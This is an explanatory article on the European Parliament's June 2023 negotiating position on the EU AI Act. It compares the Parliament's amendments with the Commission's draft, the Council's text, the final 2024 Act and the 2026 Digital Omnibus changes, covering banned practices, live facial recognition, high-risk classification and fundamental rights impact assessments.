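# The European Parliament's June 2023 negotiating position on the AI Act

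## How the Parliament reached its position

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's first general law on artificial intelligence. The position consisted of amendments to a draft that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had published in April 2021. The amendments would have lengthened the draft's list of banned uses, set duties for the developers of models such as GPT and given people new rights to complain. They were the Parliament's opening terms for talks with the governments of the member states, and the law that resulted in 2024 differs from them in many places.

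### The procedure and the Commission's draft

In most fields, only the Commission can propose an EU law. It sends its draft to the Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are directly elected, and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the national governments. Both must approve the same wording, so each first works out its own version. Their negotiators then meet with the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues to agree on a single text, which goes back to both bodies for a final vote.

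The Commission drafted the AI Act as product-safety law, modelled on the EU's rules for toys, lifts and medical devices. Some member states were already considering their own AI rules, and the Commission feared that these would fragment the single market. Under its proposal, a system that met one set of requirements could be sold anywhere in the Union. Most duties therefore fell on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name.

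How much the provider has to do depends on what the system is for. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, in *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*, describe the scheme as a pyramid with four levels of risk:

- Unacceptable risk: the proposal banned these uses outright. Social scoring of citizens by public authorities was one.
- High risk: the system is allowed only if it meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight. Software that sorts job applications falls here.
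- Limited risk: people must be told what they are dealing with, for example that they are chatting with a machine.
- Minimal risk: everything else, such as spam filters, with no new duties.

The Commission's proposal banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Those exceptions later caused the Parliament's worst dispute over the proposal.

The MEPs kept this structure but changed the law's stated purpose. The lead committees' report to the full chamber (European Parliament, 2023) shows the two versions side by side. The Commission's preamble opens with the functioning of the internal market. The Parliament's opens with the uptake of "human centric and trustworthy" AI, then lists the protection of health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment, and puts the internal market last. The MEPs also widened the legal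 basis. The Commission had relied mainly on the treaty article on the internal market and used the article on personal data only for its rules on live biometric identification by police. The Parliament wanted to base the whole law on both articles.

### The governments move first

The Council agreed its negotiating text, known as a general approach, on 6 December 2022 under the Czech presidency. Ministers supported it unanimously and hoped it would set a global standard, according to the Council's meeting summary, *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 December 2022* (2022). The governments mostly narrowed the draft. According to the Council's press release of that day, *Council of EU* (2022), they limited the definition of AI to exclude simpler software, exempted systems unlikely to do serious harm from the high-risk rules, and excluded national security,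 defence and military uses from the law. They kept the police exceptions for live biometric identification and specified when they would apply.

The governments finished first largely because the Parliament started late. The Parliament received the proposal in April 2021 and then spent seven months disputing which committee should lead. On 1 December 2021, the chairs of the political groups split the lead between the committee for the Internal Market and Consumer Protection and the committee for Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs, according to Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021). Finishing first was of limited use to the ministers because trilogues could not open until the Parliament had a position too. In December 2022 observers expected one by March 2023, according to EUROGIP's *Council of the EU calls for safe AI* (2022), but the Parliament did not reach it until June.

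### Two committees and a chatbot

Each lead committee named a rapporteur, the MEP who drafts the Parliament's text and later negotiates on its behalf. The Internal Market committee chose Brando Benifei, an Italian from the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D). Civil Liberties chose Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew Europe group. The two committees held their first joint debate on 25 January 2022, where MEPs questioned the head of the Commission's digital department for two and a half hours, according to Table.Media's *European Parliament starts negotiations on AI regulation* (2022). Five other committees submitted opinions.

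The rapporteurs' draft came before the committees in May 2022. By the end of June, MEPs had tabled some 3,000 amendments to the law, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. Negotiators for the political groups had to merge these into compromises that a majority could support, and they were still doing so when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

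ChatGPT did not fit well into the Commission's risk pyramid, which sorted systems by their purpose, because a chatbot that writes essays, code and legal letters has no single purpose. Coulter and Mukherjee note in *Behind EU lawmakers’ challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* that the Commission's 108-page proposal contained the word "chatbot" only once. Its references to AI-generated content were mostly about deepfakes. The Council's text, agreed six days after ChatGPT's release, included a provision on general-purpose AI but left the Commission to work out later how the high-risk requirements would apply.

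The Parliament was late, so it could still react to ChatGPT. Coulter and Mukherjee write that generative AI was not prominent in the lawmakers' plans as recently as February 2023. In March, Reuters' *AI vs EU* (2023) cited sources who said that ChatGPT was making agreement harder. According to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote*, the committees had planned to vote on 26 April. They voted two weeks later, and by then their text had separate rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which products like ChatGPT run. Benifei afterwards called ChatGPT "a wake-up call" in a statement for the S&D Group's *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence*.

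The political groups closed their deal on 27 April 2023. Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* describes bargaining until the last moments. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group, had a proposed ban on AI tools for general monitoring of private communications removed. In return, it accepted a wider ban on biometric identification. Earlier drafts had banned only live use, but the deal also barred police from searching recordings except for serious crimes and with a judge's prior approval.

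On 11 May the two committees adopted the text by 83 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The Parliament's press release, the European Parliament's *AI Act*, gave 84 votes in favour, and news reports repeated the figure, but the official roll call lists 83 names. Counted by political group, the names in the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) come to this:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
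|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| Greens/EFA | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The Left | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| No group | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The Left was the only group that cast no votes in favour of the text. The four groups that had made the deal cast 74 of the 83 votes in favour. The EPP cast 26, more than any other group.

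### The quarrel over live facial recognition

The EPP supported the text as a whole but had long opposed a full ban on live biometric identification. The committees voted on the ban separately on 11 May. The rapporteurs had expected a close result, but the ban passed with 58 votes for, 10 against and 36 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*.

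In early June the EPP tried again by tabling amendments for the plenary, the sitting of all MEPs. The amendments would have let police use live identification to search for missing people, prevent a terrorist attack, and find suspects wanted for serious crimes. These exceptions were close to those in the Commission's proposal.

The other groups accused the EPP of breaking the April deal, under which groups were not to table amendments of their own. An EPP representative called the accusation fake news. The EPP had negotiated a partial exemption, but accounts differ on whether it covered amendments about live use. Euractiv reported in April that the group might still try to change the rule on recordings, which would not cover live use. In June Biometric Update's *Everyone has an opinion about AI policies and regulations*, relaying later Euractiv reporting, described the exemption as a general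 flexibility on remote biometric identification. Accounts also differ on when the EPP won its concession on recordings. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on 'AI Act', EPP lobbying* places it after the committee vote of 11 May, but the text adopted that day already contained it, so Euractiv's April date is probably right.

The EPP's substantive argument was based on emergencies. In the plenary debate on 13 June, reported by Agence Europe, the French MEP Geoffroy Didier said that opponents were putting ideology before safety by refusing a tool that could protect children and stop terrorists. His Dutch colleague Jeroen Lenaers called the Commission's targeted exceptions very balanced. The EPP's text also provided for prior approval and safeguards.

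Opponents doubted that such an exception could stay narrow. The Pirate Party MEP Breyer argued in *Historic vote* (2023) that cameras have to scan every passing face to find one person, and that police would always have a reason to keep them running because courts always have many people on their wanted lists. Prior approval only partly answers this objection, because once an approved search begins, everyone in the street is still subject to it. Breyer added that false alarm rates ran as high as 99 percent and that live surveillance had never prevented a terrorist attack. Those claims concern the technology as it stood in 2023, but the objection to scanning everyone holds however accurate the cameras become. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Social Democrat, argued in the debate that people who want to hide will manage it and innocent people will suffer the consequences.

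The plenary kept the committee deal on surveillance despite pressure from both sides. It rejected the police exceptions by 335 votes to 235, Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso report. It also voted down, by 327 to 233, an EPP recital (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble) stating that the benefits could outweigh the risks in extraordinary cases. MEPs who wanted stricter rules proposed a ban on automated surveillance of people's behaviour in public, but their amendment failed by 306 votes to 277, with 38 abstentions, according to Breyer.

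MEPs then approved the whole text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. About 80 percent of those voting were in favour, almost the same share as in committee. The EPP did not make its support depend on the exceptions. Benifei said afterwards that a very large majority of the group had backed the report, as Agence Europe noted in *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban*. The rules on generative AI, which had caused much of the late work, hardly divided the chamber. Tudorache had said in the debate the day before that all the groups agreed on them.

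### What the vote did

The vote set the terms on which the rapporteurs would negotiate, but it created no obligations for companies or enforceable rights for citizens. Immediately afterwards, Tudorache asked for the file to go back to the committees for talks with the Council, under Rule 59(4) of the Parliament's rules of procedure, and the chamber agreed. According to the verbatim record, the European Parliament's *Forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2023), he added, "In fact, we start tonight." This left the Parliament's first reading open, so that MEPs could later vote on whatever text the negotiators agreed on.

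The rapporteurs had little time before the European elections in June 2024, and Tudorache had warned in May 2023 that the Parliament could not risk having to start again after them. The trilogues opened on the evening of the vote, and the next political session followed on 18 July, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Brando Benifei plans to raise issue*. Police powers were an obvious point of conflict. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Computer Weekly (2023) that the Council wanted much wider exemptions for police and immigration authorities, and that it was hard to tell which positions anyone would refuse to give up.

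Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Act entered into force that August. In 2026 the EU amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The Next Web (2026) reported that an earlier round of talks had collapsed in April.

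## The definition of AI and the banned practices

The AI Act applies only to AI systems, so its reach depends on how that term is defined. The Commission, the Council and the Parliament each wrote their own definition. To see how they differ, suppose a welfare office uses a benefits calculator. A clerk enters a family's income, rent and number of children, and the program applies fixed formulas that programmers copied from the benefits law. The program doesn't learn, and the same entries always produce the same amount.

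### What counts as an AI system

The drafters had as a model the 2019 definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, with "varying levels of autonomy". Read literally, this covers the benefits calculator, unless one decides that the program has no autonomy.

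Under the Commission proposal, software also had to be developed with a technique listed in Annex I to count as AI, and the Commission could update that list by itself. The annex covered three groups of techniques: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches; and statistical, search and optimisation methods. The calculator arguably belonged to the second group, since it consists of encoded legal rules. The third group was the most controversial. *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024) recounts critics' objection that ordinary software also relies on such methods, so almost any program would count as AI.

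Companies such as Intel and IBM wanted a narrower definition. Supporters of a broad one replied that the risks depend on what software is used for, regardless of the technique behind it. With the calculator, for example, a wrongly refused family loses the same money whether the mistake came from a fixed formula or a neural network. Critics of the broad definition objected to the cost of compliance. Estimates ranged from about €5,000 to €400,000 per company, though Trincado Castán notes that their precision is controversial.

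The Council of the EU dropped the third group to separate AI from simpler software. Its wording, quoted in *International definitions of AI*, also required that a system "infers how to achieve a given set of objectives". The calculator probably fails that test because its programmers worked out every step in advance.

The Parliament deleted Annex I (Amendment 165) and returned to wording close to the OECD's. It defined an AI system as a machine-based system that has varying levels of autonomy and generates outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". The word "implicit" covered systems that learn their goals from training data. But the definition did not require inference, so the article could again be read to cover a calculator. Only a recital supported a narrower reading, by naming learning, reasoning and modelling as the abilities that distinguish AI from simpler software.

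The OECD revised its own definition on 8 November 2023, as Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* records, a month before the negotiators agreed on the Act. The revised version also refers to explicit or implicit objectives, and it requires that a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The final Act uses nearly the same words. It therefore includes the inference test the Council wanted and, in line with the Parliament's position, does not list techniques. The 2026 amendments did not change the definition.

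Under the final Act, a plain calculator is not AI, because Recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) classify such programs as basic data processing, along with database filters and ordinary spreadsheets.

If the office buys an expert system instead, the software counts as AI under the European Commission's guidelines. Expert systems store rules and facts and work out how to combine them, and the Commission gives early programs for medical diagnosis as an example. Yet an expert system could hold the same benefit rules as the calculator and return the same amount. The Commission also mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how to tell them from the others.

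The guidelines also exclude some systems based on well-established methods such as logistic regression, partly because people have used them for many years. The Irish civil liberties group ICCL called this reasoning bizarre in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, arguing that the age of a technique should be irrelevant. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such cases.

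### Principles and AI literacy

The Parliament wanted a few common rules for every AI system that met its definition, however low the risk. Its Article 4a asked all operators, from developers to importers, to make their "best efforts" to follow six principles: human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination, and social and environmental well-being.

The article's second paragraph took away most of its force. Providers of high-risk systems and foundation models would satisfy the principles by meeting their duties elsewhere in the law. For all other systems, the principles applied "without creating new obligations under this Regulation", so an authority could hardly have fined the maker of a spam filter for ignoring them. The principles would have mattered more in technical standards, because the Commission would have had to include them in its requests to the standards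 bodies. The final Act has no such article and mentions similar principles only in a recital, as non-binding. Its present Article 4a, added in 2026, instead covers the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias.

The Parliament's Article 4b required providers and deployers (those who use a system in their work) to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy for the job. The final Act kept this duty but softened it to taking measures "to their best extent". The Digital Omnibus on AI softened it again, to a duty to "support the development" of AI literacy. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows an added sentence that frees companies from guaranteeing any particular level.

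The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that a strict duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, lists the duty among the safeguards that the Omnibus weakened. The Omnibus did weaken it, but the 2024 wording had already left companies plenty of discretion.

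### From four bans to nine

The Commission wanted to ban four practices. The Parliament rewrote all four bans and added five more (Amendments 215 to 231). The bans in the final Act have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

| Practice | Commission proposal, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
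| Manipulation | Subliminal techniques causing physical or psychological harm | Largely the same | Also deliberate manipulation or deception; any significant harm | Close to the Parliament's text |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | Age, disability | Adds social or economic situation | Also adds personality traits | Age, disability, social or economic situation |
| Social scoring | By public authorities | Private bodies too | Private bodies too | Private bodies too |
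| Sorting people by sensitive traits from biometric data | No ban | No ban | Any sensitive or protected trait | A short list of traits, with a police exemption |
| Predictive policing | No ban | No ban | Predictions from profiling, location or past crimes | Predictions about individuals based solely on profiling or personality |
| Scraping faces for databases | No ban | No ban | Untargeted scraping | Untargeted scraping |
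| Emotion recognition | No ban | No ban | Policing, borders, work, education | Work and education, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Live biometric identification in public | Police use, with three exceptions | Police use, with wider exceptions | All use | Police use, with three exceptions |
| Biometric searches of recordings | No ban | No ban | All use, except police searches for serious crimes with a judge's approval | No ban, but conditions for police |

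The Commission's ban on manipulation covered only techniques that people cannot consciously notice. It would not have applied to a chatbot that openly lied to a pensioner to get their savings, because the lie is not subliminal and the ban did not cover financial harm. The Parliament's version covered such a case if the harm was significant and the deception clearly impaired the person's ability to decide. MEPs also exempted approved therapies to which patients consent. The negotiators kept most of this wording but left the therapy exemption out of the article.

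The Parliament went furthest on vulnerabilities, adding "known or predicted personality traits" to those that AI systems could not exploit. This could have banned a gambling site from using AI to find impulsive players and push them into ruinous bets. The final Act follows the Council in leaving personality out, though the ban on manipulation might still cover such a site.

Social scoring was the easiest ban to agree on because the Council had already extended it to private companies. No version banned every score. A score is illegal only if it leads to someone being treated badly in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to what they did. A bank may still judge borrowers by how they repaid earlier loans.

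The ban on biometric categorisation narrowed during the negotiations. The European Parliament's summary of its June position, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists gender, race, ethnic origin, citizenship status, religion and political orientation as examples of forbidden categories. The final Act covers race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, and sex life or sexual orientation. It omits gender and citizenship, and still allows police to categorise biometric data.

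The final Act narrowed the ban on predictive policing even more. The Parliament would have banned risk assessments of people or groups based on profiles, personality traits, location or past crimes. The final Act bans a prediction only if it concerns an individual and rests "solely" on profiling or personality traits. Police software that also uses facts linked directly to a crime can fall outside the ban if it supports a human assessment.

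The ban on scraping remained almost unchanged. EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) names Clearview AI, whose face-search service relies on photos collected from the internet, as the kind of business the ban targets.

The Parliament's ban on emotion recognition applied in four settings, and the final Act dropped two of them, policing and borders. EDRi had argued that the technology should not be allowed in any setting, because it is intrusive and its scientific basis is flimsy. No version of the ban would have stopped a shop from scanning its customers' faces for signs of anger.

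### How full was the "full ban"?

The Parliament's press release of 14 June 2023 announced a "full ban" on AI for biometric surveillance, emotion recognition and predictive policing. The text came close to a full ban on live identification in public places, prohibiting it for everyone, with no exceptions for the police. The Commission and the Council had restricted only police use, so their versions of the Act would not have stopped a shopping centre from running live face recognition.

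But the Parliament banned only the *use* of live identification. Most of its other bans also covered "placing on the market", so nobody could have sold those systems in the EU. A company could therefore have kept developing and selling live identification systems for places closed to the public or for customers abroad. Amnesty International (2023) wanted the final law to ban development, sale and export as well, arguing that no safeguard could make the technology compatible with human rights.

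The Parliament's Amendment 147 extended the law to EU providers that market systems outside the Union if the list of bans covers those systems. The Parliament banned only the use of live identification, so the amendment would probably not have stopped its export, but it could have covered scraping tools or emotion recognition. The final Act dropped the clause, and EDRi still complained in 2026 that companies may export systems that are illegal in the EU.

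The larger gap in the ban concerned recordings, which an exception won by the EPP let police search with a judge's approval, but only for a specific serious crime that had already happened. The crimes were those listed in Article 83(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which include terrorism, human trafficking and organised crime. EDRi argued that searching recordings can do as much harm as live scanning.

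Amnesty International also criticised the Parliament for not banning risk assessments that profile migrants, or forecasts that authorities use to stop people from reaching a border.

The governments wanted to give the police more freedom. Pingen (2023), in *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, reports that the Council adapted the rules to the particular characteristics of police work. The Council meant to allow live identification only in exceptional cases where it was strictly necessary, such as preventing a terrorist attack. EDRi notes that Austria and Germany openly disagreed with such wide use.

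The case for exceptions is strongest when a life is at risk, but the drafts allowed exceptions well beyond such cases. According to EDRi, the Commission proposal would have allowed the use of cameras to look for people suspected of smuggling exotic plants. The final Act has a shorter list of offences, and the offence must carry a possible sentence of at least four years, up from three.

### A missing child at a station

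Suppose a nine-year-old girl disappears on her way home from school, and a witness thinks she went into the main station. The police have a recent photograph of her. They first want to connect the station's cameras to software that compares every passing face with the photograph.

Under the Commission proposal, police could use facial recognition on live camera footage to look for a missing girl if national law allowed it, because one exception covered searches for potential victims of crime, including missing children. They needed approval from a judge or an independent authority, but in an emergency they could request it after starting the search. The Council also kept an exception for potential victims. The Parliament's position made the search illegal. Officers could watch the screens themselves, but they could not use software to look for the girl's face.

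The final Act allows the search, again only if national law does. Its exception covers missing persons in general, so the police do not have to show that the person may be the victim of a crime. They must assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system, though in an emergency they can register it afterwards. In urgent cases they can also start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data.

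The live search finds nothing, so the police search the previous afternoon's recordings to see whether she boarded a train. Neither the Commission's text nor the Council's banned searching recordings in this way. The Parliament's text allowed it only if a judge approved and the search was connected to a serious crime that had already taken place. Evidence of trafficking could have been enough. If the girl had simply run away, the police could not have used the software even with a judge's approval.

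Under the final Act they can search the recordings. The Act forbids untargeted searches but allows searches for a specific missing person. It requires approval within 48 hours only for searches for suspects and convicted offenders, so the Act itself does not require approval to look for the girl. National law may be stricter.

Searching for a missing child is the hardest case for the Parliament's position, because the search could save the child and most people would want it. The objection to scanning every passer-by still applies. EDRi, citing the EU's data protection supervisor, warned that police routinely use missing children and terrorism to justify near-permanent surveillance. A ban without exceptions prevents that, but it also rules out searches in real emergencies. The final Act permits these searches and relies on time limits, approvals and national laws to keep them from becoming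 routine.

### The 2026 ban on "nudifier" apps

The Parliament's 2023 list did not include apps that turn an ordinary photo of someone into a realistic nude. The Digital Omnibus on AI later banned them, along with AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Neither ban was in the Commission's proposal of November 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, traces both to the negotiating positions that the Council and the Parliament adopted in 2026. The Parliament approved the whole Omnibus in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps and AI systems*.

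The nudifier ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. Unlike the Parliament's ban on live identification, it applies to sale as well as use. A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system made to produce such material. A general image generator can also be illegal if users can easily and repeatedly produce such images with it and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Users break the law only if they set out to make such material.

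The European Union did not extend the nudifier ban to cartoonish images or to edits that expose nothing new. Its examples of safeguards were filters and training a model to refuse requests for banned images. EDRi acknowledged that the two bans were meant to address real harms but called them rushed. It argued that lawmakers should have used the Act's Article 112 procedure, under which the Commission regularly reviews the list of banned practices.

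## High-risk systems and fundamental rights impact assessments

Most of the AI Act deals with high-risk systems. Its requirements for these systems are expensive to meet, so it matters a great deal which systems count as high-risk.

### Two routes to the high-risk label

Under the first route, which concerns product safety, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one, and an independent body has to check that product before sale. The drafts hardly differed on this route. The Parliament wanted to count only checks related to health and safety (Amendment 233), but the final Act left those words out. The idea returned in 2026, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act shows that a product no longer meets the test if it needs an outside check solely for other reasons, such as radio interference.

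The second route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Under the Commission proposal, every system intended for a listed use was high-risk. This rule was easy to apply, but it arguably also covered trivial tools, such as a program that only puts CVs into a common layout. The Council exempted systems whose output was purely accessory to a decision and so unlikely to cause a significant risk. The layout program would probably have been exempt, while a program that ranks applicants would not.

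The Parliament asked how much harm the system could do (Amendments 234 to 237). A provider would have gone through these steps:

1. Check whether the system falls under a use in Annex III.
2. Judge whether it poses a "significant risk" of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. For critical infrastructure, harm to the environment counted as well.
3. If it does, meet the high-risk requirements. If not, send the national authority a notification with reasons, or send it to the AI Office if the system is meant for several countries.
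4. Wait up to three months for an objection, or start selling at once and risk a fine if the classification turns out to be wrong.

The authority had to reply only if it disagreed, so no reply amounted to approval. The Parliament defined a significant risk by its severity, intensity, probability and duration, and by its ability to affect one person, many people or a particular group, which leaves much to judgement. MEPs wanted the Commission to explain the test in guidelines six months before the law entered into force. Under the final Act's timetable, the guidelines would have been due in February 2024, before the Parliament voted on the text.

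The final Act starts from the Commission's rule that everything in Annex III is high-risk, then exempts systems that pose no significant risk. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives the four conditions, of which a system must meet at least one. The examples here follow the Act's preamble:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate applications.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a document.
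- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. A school could use such a tool to check whether a teacher's marks are out of line with earlier ones.
- It only prepares for an assessment, for instance by translating documents.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for instance to predict their performance at work.

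Under the final Act, a provider that claims an exemption must write down its assessment before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. It has to show the assessment to an authority only on request. The final Act has a more precise test than the Parliament's, but it dropped the notification requirement and the three-month review.

### Who should judge the risk?

Critics, including digital rights groups, objected that such a filter amounts to self-regulation, because the company that would pay for compliance decides whether it has to comply. The Parliament's notification requirement only partly addressed this objection. An understaffed authority could miss a doubtful case among hundreds of notifications, and if it did not object within three months, the provider could sell the system. Careful companies could also lose business to competitors that interpreted the exemption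 more broadly.

There is still a good case for a filter. Without one, the maker of the CV layout program would have to do the same paperwork as the maker of a program that rejects applicants, and regulators would spend time on both. Providers also know their systems best and can make a first assessment quickly. It is harder to make sure that somebody else checks that assessment. The Parliament's version was better in this respect, since an authority at least received every claim and the reasons for it.

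The Digital Omnibus on AI made it a little harder for outsiders, such as trade unions and journalists, to check companies' exemption claims. Providers still have to register exempted systems and state which exemption they claim, but the entry no longer includes a summary of their reasons or the countries where the system is available. The European Union justified the shorter entry as more proportionate and noted that authorities can still request the full assessment.

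The Commission's guidance on borderline cases was also late. The Act required it to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but in May it was still consulting on a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (European Commission, 2026).

### Changes to Annex III

While the filter let some systems out, the Parliament also made the list longer. Several of its additions survived:

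| Parliament's addition, 2023 | In the final Act? |
|---|---|
| Influencing elections or how people vote | Yes |
| Recommender systems of very large social media platforms | No |
| Deciding who can get health or life insurance | Yes, worded as risk assessment and pricing |
| Detecting cheating in exams | Yes |
| Assessing what level of education a person should receive | Yes |
| Border surveillance that detects, recognises or identifies people | Yes, except checks of travel documents |
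| Forecasting migration and border crossings | No |
| Sorting emergency calls and emergency patients | Yes |

The Council had also listed some of these uses, such as health and life insurance. The entry on elections leaves out tools that voters never encounter, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics.

The entry on recommender systems would have covered the software that chooses which user posts people see on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Such software can affect what a large part of the public reads about politics. But the EU's Digital Services Act already requires these platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, and to undergo audits. High-risk status would have added duties designed for tools like credit scoring, and it is hard to see how one of them, human oversight, would work for software that makes millions of choices an hour.

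MEPs removed police tools for predicting crimes from Annex III because they had decided to ban them. The final Act has a narrower ban, so it lists some police risk assessments as high-risk again. The Parliament also removed police software for detecting deepfakes from the annex, without banning it. For credit scoring, it deleted the Commission's exemption for small providers that use their own tools, and exempted fraud detection instead.

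The Parliament and the Commission also disagreed on how the list could change. Under the Commission proposal, the Commission could add new uses by itself, such as a new kind of hiring software, but only within the eight areas already in Annex III. The Parliament wanted to let it add whole areas too, and remove uses that had become harmless. The final Act allows the removals but keeps the limit on additions, so adding a new area requires an amendment to the Act.

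### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The Parliament wanted deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system (Article 29a, Amendment 413), because a provider testing a system before sale cannot know everything about how customers will use it. For example, software that flags suspicious benefit claims may do little harm in an office where staff investigate each flag, but a lot in one where payments stop automatically. Neither the Commission proposal nor the Council's text included this requirement. The Commission proposal would only have required deployers to use the provider's information in any data protection impact assessment already required under EU privacy law.

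The Parliament's duty applied to public and private deployers of any high-risk system under Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. They had to describe:

- the purpose of the system, and where and for how long they would use it;
- the groups of people it was likely to affect;
- whether its use complied with the law on fundamental rights, and its foreseeable effects on those rights;
- the specific risks to marginalised or vulnerable people, and any foreseeable harm to the environment;
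- a detailed plan for reducing the harms;
- the arrangements for human oversight, complaints and redress.

If the deployer could not draw up a detailed plan for reducing the risks, it had to refrain from using the system and inform the provider and the national authority. This was the strictest part of the article, but it relied on the deployer's own judgement. No authority had to approve the plan, so a company could have written a weak one and gone ahead.

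Parliament's position required deployers assessing a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights to notify the supervisory authority and, as far as possible, involve representatives of the people affected, such as equality bodies, consumer agencies and trade unions. These representatives had six weeks to respond. Small and medium-sized companies could skip this step. Public authorities and the large technology companies that the EU designates as "gatekeepers" had to publish a summary of the results. Deployers could reuse an earlier assessment for similar cases, but they needed a new one if circumstances changed.

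The six weeks would have delayed every larger company's first use of a hiring or credit tool, even when nobody had anything to add. But people outside the company may notice problems that its managers miss. A disability organisation, for instance, might know that a video interview tool gives low scores to people with a speech impairment.

The final Act kept the assessment as Article 27 but cut it down. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Most other private deployers are exempt. Deployers that are covered must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, as well as whom it may affect, the specific risks of harm, and the human oversight. They must also set out what they will do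 if the risks materialise.

The last item in Article 27 requires the deployer to say how it will respond once harm occurs, whereas MEPs wanted a plan to reduce the harm before anyone used the system. Article 27 does not require deployers to refrain from using the system if they have no adequate plan, nor does it include the six-week consultation. The deployer must send its results to the authority on a standard form. A separate rule partly preserves the publication requirement by making public authorities, except police and migration authorities, put a summary in the EU database.

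*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. Both criticisms are fair when the article is compared with the Parliament's version. But Article 27 still covers welfare offices and banks, whose decisions people often cannot avoid.

### Complaints and explanations

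Besides impact assessments, the Parliament wanted to give individuals rights, which the Commission's product-safety draft had not done. Under the Parliament's Article 68a, people could complain to a national authority if they believed an AI system relating to them broke the law. Article 68b let them go to court if the authority ignored the complaint or told them nothing for three months. Another amendment would have allowed consumer organisations to bring collective lawsuits under the Act.

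The final Act lets any person or organisation complain, even if the system has not affected them, which is similar to what the Council had proposed. But authorities only have to take complaints into account in their supervision and handle them under their own procedures. The Act does not include the Parliament's proposed specific right to sue an authority that fails to respond.

The final Act kept more of the Parliament's right to an explanation. The Parliament's Article 68c applied when a deployer based a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision had legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and that person believed it had harmed them. The deployer had to explain the system's role, the main parameters of the decision and the input data. The European Commission's *Article 86* page shows a similar right in the final Act, but the deployer must explain only the system's role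 and the main elements of the decision. Harm to a person's "socio-economic well-being" is no longer enough by itself to give them this right.

The right in Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, cites the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people information about certain automated decisions. Article 86 is most useful when a person makes the final decision using an AI score, since the GDPR may not cover such cases.

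### The postponement of 2026

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses in Annex III, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The postponement covers the filter and the fundamental rights impact assessment.

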